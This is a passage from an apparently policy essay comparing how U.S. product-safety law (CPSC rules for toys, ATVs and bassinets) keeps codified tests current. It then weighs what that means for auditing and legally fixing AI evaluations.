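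Brundage and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise or lag behind the industry, and they propose accreditation for auditors, a body to oversee them, and terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Their co-authors include staff of METR and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Organisations like these have relevant experience, but they would also benefit from accreditation rules that matched the methods they already use. A new group with a better evaluation might have to meet criteria that the first auditors had helped write.

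Insurers might also come to have a stake in AI evaluations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to set premiums using evaluation scores, because they lack long records of past losses. An insurer that had priced hundreds of policies on one test would want later scores to be comparable. But it would lose money if the test stopped predicting harm, so it would have more reason than the auditor or the developer to find out when that happens. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity, and they might do something similar for AI.

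Spending on tasks and equipment is therefore unlikely by itself to entrench an AI evaluation, because the sums are modest and developers can share them. Auditors' interest in keeping existing tests is a more serious risk, especially for safety tests. METR and Epoch AI revised their tests promptly, but neither was selling a passing result that a developer could use in court, so this is weak evidence of what paid auditors would do. Better evidence will have to come from California's designated verifiers, whose criteria are not due until 2028.

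## Ways to keep a codified test open to change

A legislature that writes a test into law can also set a process for changing it. Congress did this for toys and all-terrain vehicles in 2008, and the published rules show how often the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has adopted a new edition since, what it refused, and how long each step took. There is less evidence from product safety about other ways to keep a test open to change, so the case for them rests more on reasoning.

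### Update triggers

An update trigger obliges an agency to respond when a standards body revises a document that the law refers to, and it may set a deadline. The U.S. Code's *All-terrain vehicles* required CPSC to make a 2007 industry standard mandatory. When the standards body revises that standard, CPSC has 120 days to propose adopting the changes it finds reasonably related to safe performance, and 180 days from the proposal to issue the final rule. Congress also exempted these amendments from the two sections that govern CPSC's ordinary safety rules.

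CPSC has updated the rule three times, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Federal Register's *Standard for All-Terrain Vehicles* (2024) gives the dates for the latest update. The manufacturers' association, SVIA, began work on the new edition in September 2018 and notified CPSC on 21 March 2023. CPSC published its proposal 128 days later, about a week over the limit, and its final rule 180 days after that. Manufacturers had until 1 January 2025 to comply. The update therefore spent four and a half years in committee and ten months at CPSC, and manufacturers then had eleven months to prepare.

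The 2023 edition set the first limits on the vehicle's surface temperature and the first tests for fuel leaks. In one leak test, a technician chills a fuel tank for 24 hours and drops a steel ball onto it from 1.3 metres. CPSC rejected a clause that would have let makers supply the owner's manual only in electronic form, because people ride these vehicles in places without a phone signal. It estimated that the paperwork would cost the whole industry about $16,000 a year, not counting the tests themselves.

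The trigger covers only the committee's changes. When the Consumer Federation of America asked for seat belts and roll cages, CPSC replied that the request was unrelated to the 2023 revisions. The agency can add its own requirements, but only through its ordinary procedure.

Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, a new edition of ASTM's toy standard becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies CPSC, unless CPSC objects within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. If CPSC does nothing, toymakers must follow the new edition, whereas ATV makers would keep following the old edition of their own standard.

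CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) lists five revisions since Congress adopted the 2007 edition. ASTM sent notice of the latest on 23 October 2023, and it became mandatory on 20 April 2024. CPSC still had to publish a direct final rule to update the edition named in the Code of Federal Regulations. A serious objection would have stopped that rule, but presumably the new edition would have become mandatory anyway, because the statute itself adopts it.

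CPSC has used its veto on toys. It adopted the 2017 edition of ASTM's toy standard except for a clause, added without a committee ballot, that in effect exempted push and pull toys from a noise limit of 85 decibels. In 2023 ASTM set a limit of 94 decibels for these toys when a child is moving them. CPSC judged the two limits equally safe because the child's ear is farther from these toys than the old limit assumed. Laboratories measure the noise 50 centimetres from the toy. The old limit assumed that the ear was 25 centimetres away, where the noise from a toy that measures 85 decibels would reach about 91. A standing toddler's ear is about 63.5 centimetres from a noisy rear wheel. Between 50 and 63.5 centimetres the sound loses 20 × log₁₀(63.5/50), or 2.1 decibels, so the noise from a toy that measures 94 is about 92 at the ear.

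The U.S. Code sets the same 90- and 180-day periods for infant products, but CPSC has rejected more revisions in this area. In September 2022 it unanimously rejected a revised ASTM standard for bassinets. The *Joint Statement of Chair Hoehn-Saric and Commissioners Trumka and Boyle* (2022) says the revision would have made bassinets less safe and let firms get around a separate rule on infant sleep products. Consumer Reports (2022) had urged CPSC to keep the existing standard, noting that it requires a stand because parents can put a product without one on a table or couch. According to a CPSC notice, the agency also accepted a 2022 revision of another ASTM document for cribs but rejected it for play yards.

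In December 2025 CPSC accepted a new edition of the bassinet standard as written. Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Finalizes 2025 Bassinets and Cradles Safety Standard* (2025) attributes this to close collaboration between CPSC and ASTM staff. For both bassinets and push toys, a refusal led to an edition that the agency could accept, after three years in one case and six in the other.

A trigger also depends on someone sending the notice. According to CPSC (2025), nobody notified the agency about changes to the bassinet standard until the fifth revision, so the time limit never began for the first four.

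| Product | CPSC's task | If CPSC does nothing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-terrain vehicles | Propose within 120 days, finish within 180 more | Old edition stays | Updated in 2012, 2018 and 2024, without the electronic-only manual |
| Toys | Object within 90 days | New edition binds after 180 days | Five revisions, one clause refused in 2017 |
| Bassinets | Object within 90 days | New edition binds after 180 days | Refused in 2022, accepted in 2025 |

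Which default is better depends on how often committees make a standard worse. Suppose that eight of every ten new editions prevent 10 injuries a year each, the other two cause 30 each, and the agency has too few staff to review any of them. Under the toy default all ten take effect, preventing 80 injuries a year and causing 60, a net gain of 20. Under the ATV default the old edition stays in force. If three of the ten editions are harmful, the toy default prevents 70 injuries and causes 90. An agency that reviews new editions can get most of the benefit under either default.

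### Dynamic references and expiry dates

With a dynamic reference, each new edition of a standard becomes law without a decision by the agency. Federal agencies may not use one, and the toy rule is the nearest federal equivalent in product safety. If the toy committee kept to its past pace, a dynamic reference would bring in a new edition roughly every three years. This would cost the government almost nothing, but nobody outside the committee could refuse a bad edition. ACUS recommends that agencies consider taking part in the committees' work so that they know what is coming. An official who takes part can at least argue against a weaker test before the committee votes.

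An expiry date makes a test lapse unless the regulator renews it. The Office of the Federal Register came closest to this with yearly approvals, which it abandoned as impractical. With more than 9,500 references to standards in the Code of Federal Regulations, even a ten-year expiry would require about 950 renewals a year, and busy officials would probably approve most of them without reading them.

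The law also has to state what happens when a test lapses. If no requirement replaces it, a kettle maker that dislikes all testing has a reason to delay the renewal. If the old test stays until a new one is ready, the expiry date has no effect. A better fallback is a general duty to sell safe kettles. This exposes makers to more uncertainty than either test, so they have a reason to want a prompt replacement.

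Congress has also limited early changes to a rule instead of giving it an expiry date. The U.S. Code's provisions on furniture tip-overs require CPSC to consider revisions by the standards body, but bar it from starting to change the rule on its own initiative until five years after the law passed in December 2022. This gives manufacturers time to recover the cost of redesigning their dressers.

### Running two tests, listing methods, or naming only the outcome

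A regulator can run the old and new tests side by side for a limited time. While the European Union was changing its emissions test, new cars got results from both tests, so officials could convert the limit. American child-seat makers may certify to the new test bench before it becomes compulsory in December 2026. Letting each maker choose when to switch spreads out the demand for laboratories, but it produces poor data for converting between the tests, because makers whose seats do well on the new bench will switch first.

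The extra cost is one more test per product. If a kettle test costs $5,000 and there are 100 models on sale, testing every model both ways adds $500,000, while testing a random sample of 20 adds $100,000 and may be enough to set the new limit. Both of the real arrangements worked because they had an end date, but each replaced the test only once and neither led to regular revisions.

With a methods list, the law states the property that a product must have, and an expert body keeps a list of accepted ways to show it. The EU's harmonised standards work similarly, and the standards bodies can revise them without reopening the legislation, though the process can still be slow. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European bodies were due to deliver their standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025 and were then expected to finish in early 2026.

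If makers may choose any method on the list, adding a more realistic one never makes the law stricter. Suppose the limit is 50 millilitres and a kettle leaks 40 under one listed method, 48 under another and 55 under a third. Its maker will choose one of the first two. To make the law stricter, the body has to delete the old methods, and makers who rely on them will fight the deletion much as they would fight an amendment.

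A law can also state only the outcome, such as that kettles must not scald people, and let the firm choose the test. The law then contains no test that could go out of date, and firms can change their tests every year without anyone's permission. The drawback is that firms can't be sure which test a regulator will accept. NHTSA lost over the pelvic block because of similar uncertainty about one part of a test, and here the uncertainty covers the whole test. Several AI laws now in force take this form.

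| Mechanism | Designs that weaken it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Update trigger, dynamic reference, methods list | Documents that the standards body never revises |
| Comparability | Running both tests | The fight over where to set the new limit |
| Sunk costs | Running both tests until a fixed date | Equipment and designs that outlast the overlap |
| Liability protection | Expiry date, outcome rule | Any protection that a statute attaches to a pass |
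| Slow rulemaking | Toy-style trigger, methods list | Tests that the agency writes itself |

A trigger would not have helped with the seat-back test, because the SAE has not revised its own figure since 1968. It would not have helped with headlamps either. A methods list could have included the separate SAE document on adaptive beams, but only if the rest of the lighting rule allowed the lamps.

Liability protection is the hardest of the five to address through procedure. A maker that can defeat lawsuits by passing the current test will lobby to keep that test, whether a committee, an agency or a list-keeper decides. The more direct remedy is to limit how far passing the test protects a maker in court, as the saving clause in the vehicle safety act does. An expiry date helps a little, because makers cannot count on the protection lasting.

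### The case against easy revision

Every design that makes a test easier to improve also makes it easier to weaken, and the people best placed to revise a test are often those who have to pass it. The toy trigger comes close to the private lawmaking that Bremer objects to in dynamic references, because a revision can become law if the officials who answer to the public stay silent. CPSC caught the push-toy clause, which had no committee vote behind it, but there is no way to know how many clauses agencies have missed.

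Ninety days is a short time for staff to find every sentence that weakens the test in a long technical document. Suppose a revision contains three such sentences and staff have a 90 percent chance of spotting each. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) that they miss at least one. The committee can try again in the next edition, and the new text becomes the baseline for judging whether later revisions improve safety. Over several editions, a test could become much weaker even though no one proposed weakening it.

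Notice-and-comment rulemaking is slow partly because it guards against this. It also protects a good test from a government that wants to repeal it.

Firms also need stability, and small ones need it most. SVIA told CPSC that a new ATV model takes two or more years to develop and asked for an effective date no earlier than 30 September 2025. CPSC set one nine months earlier. This case shows little about how a small company would cope, because all 14 domestic ATV makers that CPSC identified were too large to count as small businesses. A toymaker with five employees has to work out what changed in each new edition and perhaps test again, while a large competitor can spread the same work over far more toys. New editions can come quickly. In its *Notice of Availability of Updated ASTM Standard* (2024), CPSC sought comments on a revised standard for containers sold with fuel in them, about six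 months after making the previous edition mandatory.

An open-ended duty to keep a test current has the opposite problem, because it may produce nothing. The toy statute also orders CPSC to review its toy rules "periodically" so that they give the highest feasible level of safety. Unlike the 90-day clause, this duty has no deadline, so anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to persuade a court that the agency had waited too long. California's duty to review its criteria for AI verifiers "regularly" has the same defect.

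These objections are strong against dynamic references, which leave no one able to refuse a new edition. They are much weaker against a trigger that requires a public agency to decide by a fixed date and lets it reject part of an edition. CPSC's refusals on bassinets, push toys and manuals show that an agency can do this when it has the staff and the will. An agency without them would be safer with the ATV default, which keeps the old test if the agency does nothing.

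### Fixing AI tests early or late

For AI, the dispute is about when a law should name exact tests at all. *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and co-authors, 2024) recommends that regulators of the most capable AI systems start with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. The argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The case for waiting to write specific rules weakens if any of these stops being true.

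Ho and colleagues would have the law impose a continuing duty to evaluate AI systems in use through pilots, randomised trials, quality checks and performance measurement, because a static benchmark cannot show how a system behaves with real users. They argue that American laws on government performance, evidence and procurement already provide much of the authority for this. Their account of federal memos on agencies' own use of AI gives some reason to think that such duties can last. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's categories of AI but kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring. A later administration could still withdraw a memo, and Ho and colleagues regard independence and funding as the central difficulties. For example, an agency that evaluates a system it has already bought may not want to find faults.

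Tamponi and colleagues propose that the European standards bodies keep a living repository of methods and benchmarks suited to different uses, to which developers could propose additions. They study robustness, the AI Act's requirement that a system keep performing well when its inputs change, and show that one fixed test could cover little of it. In one of their examples, researchers tested an image classifier for kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images. Another classifier, which detects signs of tuberculosis, was trained on Chinese chest X-rays and tested on American ones. Passing either test would reveal little about how a classifier would do on the other.

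Such a catalogue needs constant upkeep. The closest existing example, the OECD's collection of tools and metrics, is out of date, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge. Newly proposed methods would also be for information only until the standards bodies adopted them, so a firm that used the best new test might still have to run the old one to be legally presumed compliant.

One argument for setting firm tests soon is that developers may otherwise set their own. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact, and a yearly audit would check whether it had followed that framework. Manufacturers who could set their own product tests this way would rarely fail them. Khan also doubts that adaptable institutions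 solve the problem. She argues that "adaptive" in practice means "discretionary", and that a body which keeps updating its standards stays open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. That influence matters because whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute looks neutral.

Amodei's proposal for outside testing, with a government power to block releases, is closest to the firm approach. Khan's remedies are mostly about who does the work. She would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep final authorship of the methods. She also asks Congress to consider government testers, since there are only about five leading developers, and would have a regulator receive the unredacted reports.

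The strongest argument against requiring firm tests now is that some of them do not exist. Nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, and a test that officials invented to meet a deadline could be worse than none, because a pass would give people false reassurance. In a discouraging precedent that Khan describes, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government still had not settled which incidents firms must report. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where evaluators already run tests in simulated networks. A legislature could reasonably require a specific dated version of a test there while leaving loss of control to principles for now.

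If a law does fix a test, the choice of trigger for updating it matters a great deal. The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from launch to saturation in 14 months. Under the toy trigger, a new edition takes legal force six months after notice, well within that period, but the latest ATV update took 21 months. Neither figure includes the time the standards body spends writing the new edition, so an AI evaluation body would have to work far faster than the ATV committee did.

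The default after a missed deadline needs the same care. OpenAI's framework would require a government evaluation before release, but a developer could release its model without penalty if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. A missed toy deadline puts into effect an edition that a committee has at least examined, whereas a missed deadline under OpenAI's framework would allow the release of a model whose government evaluation was unfinished.
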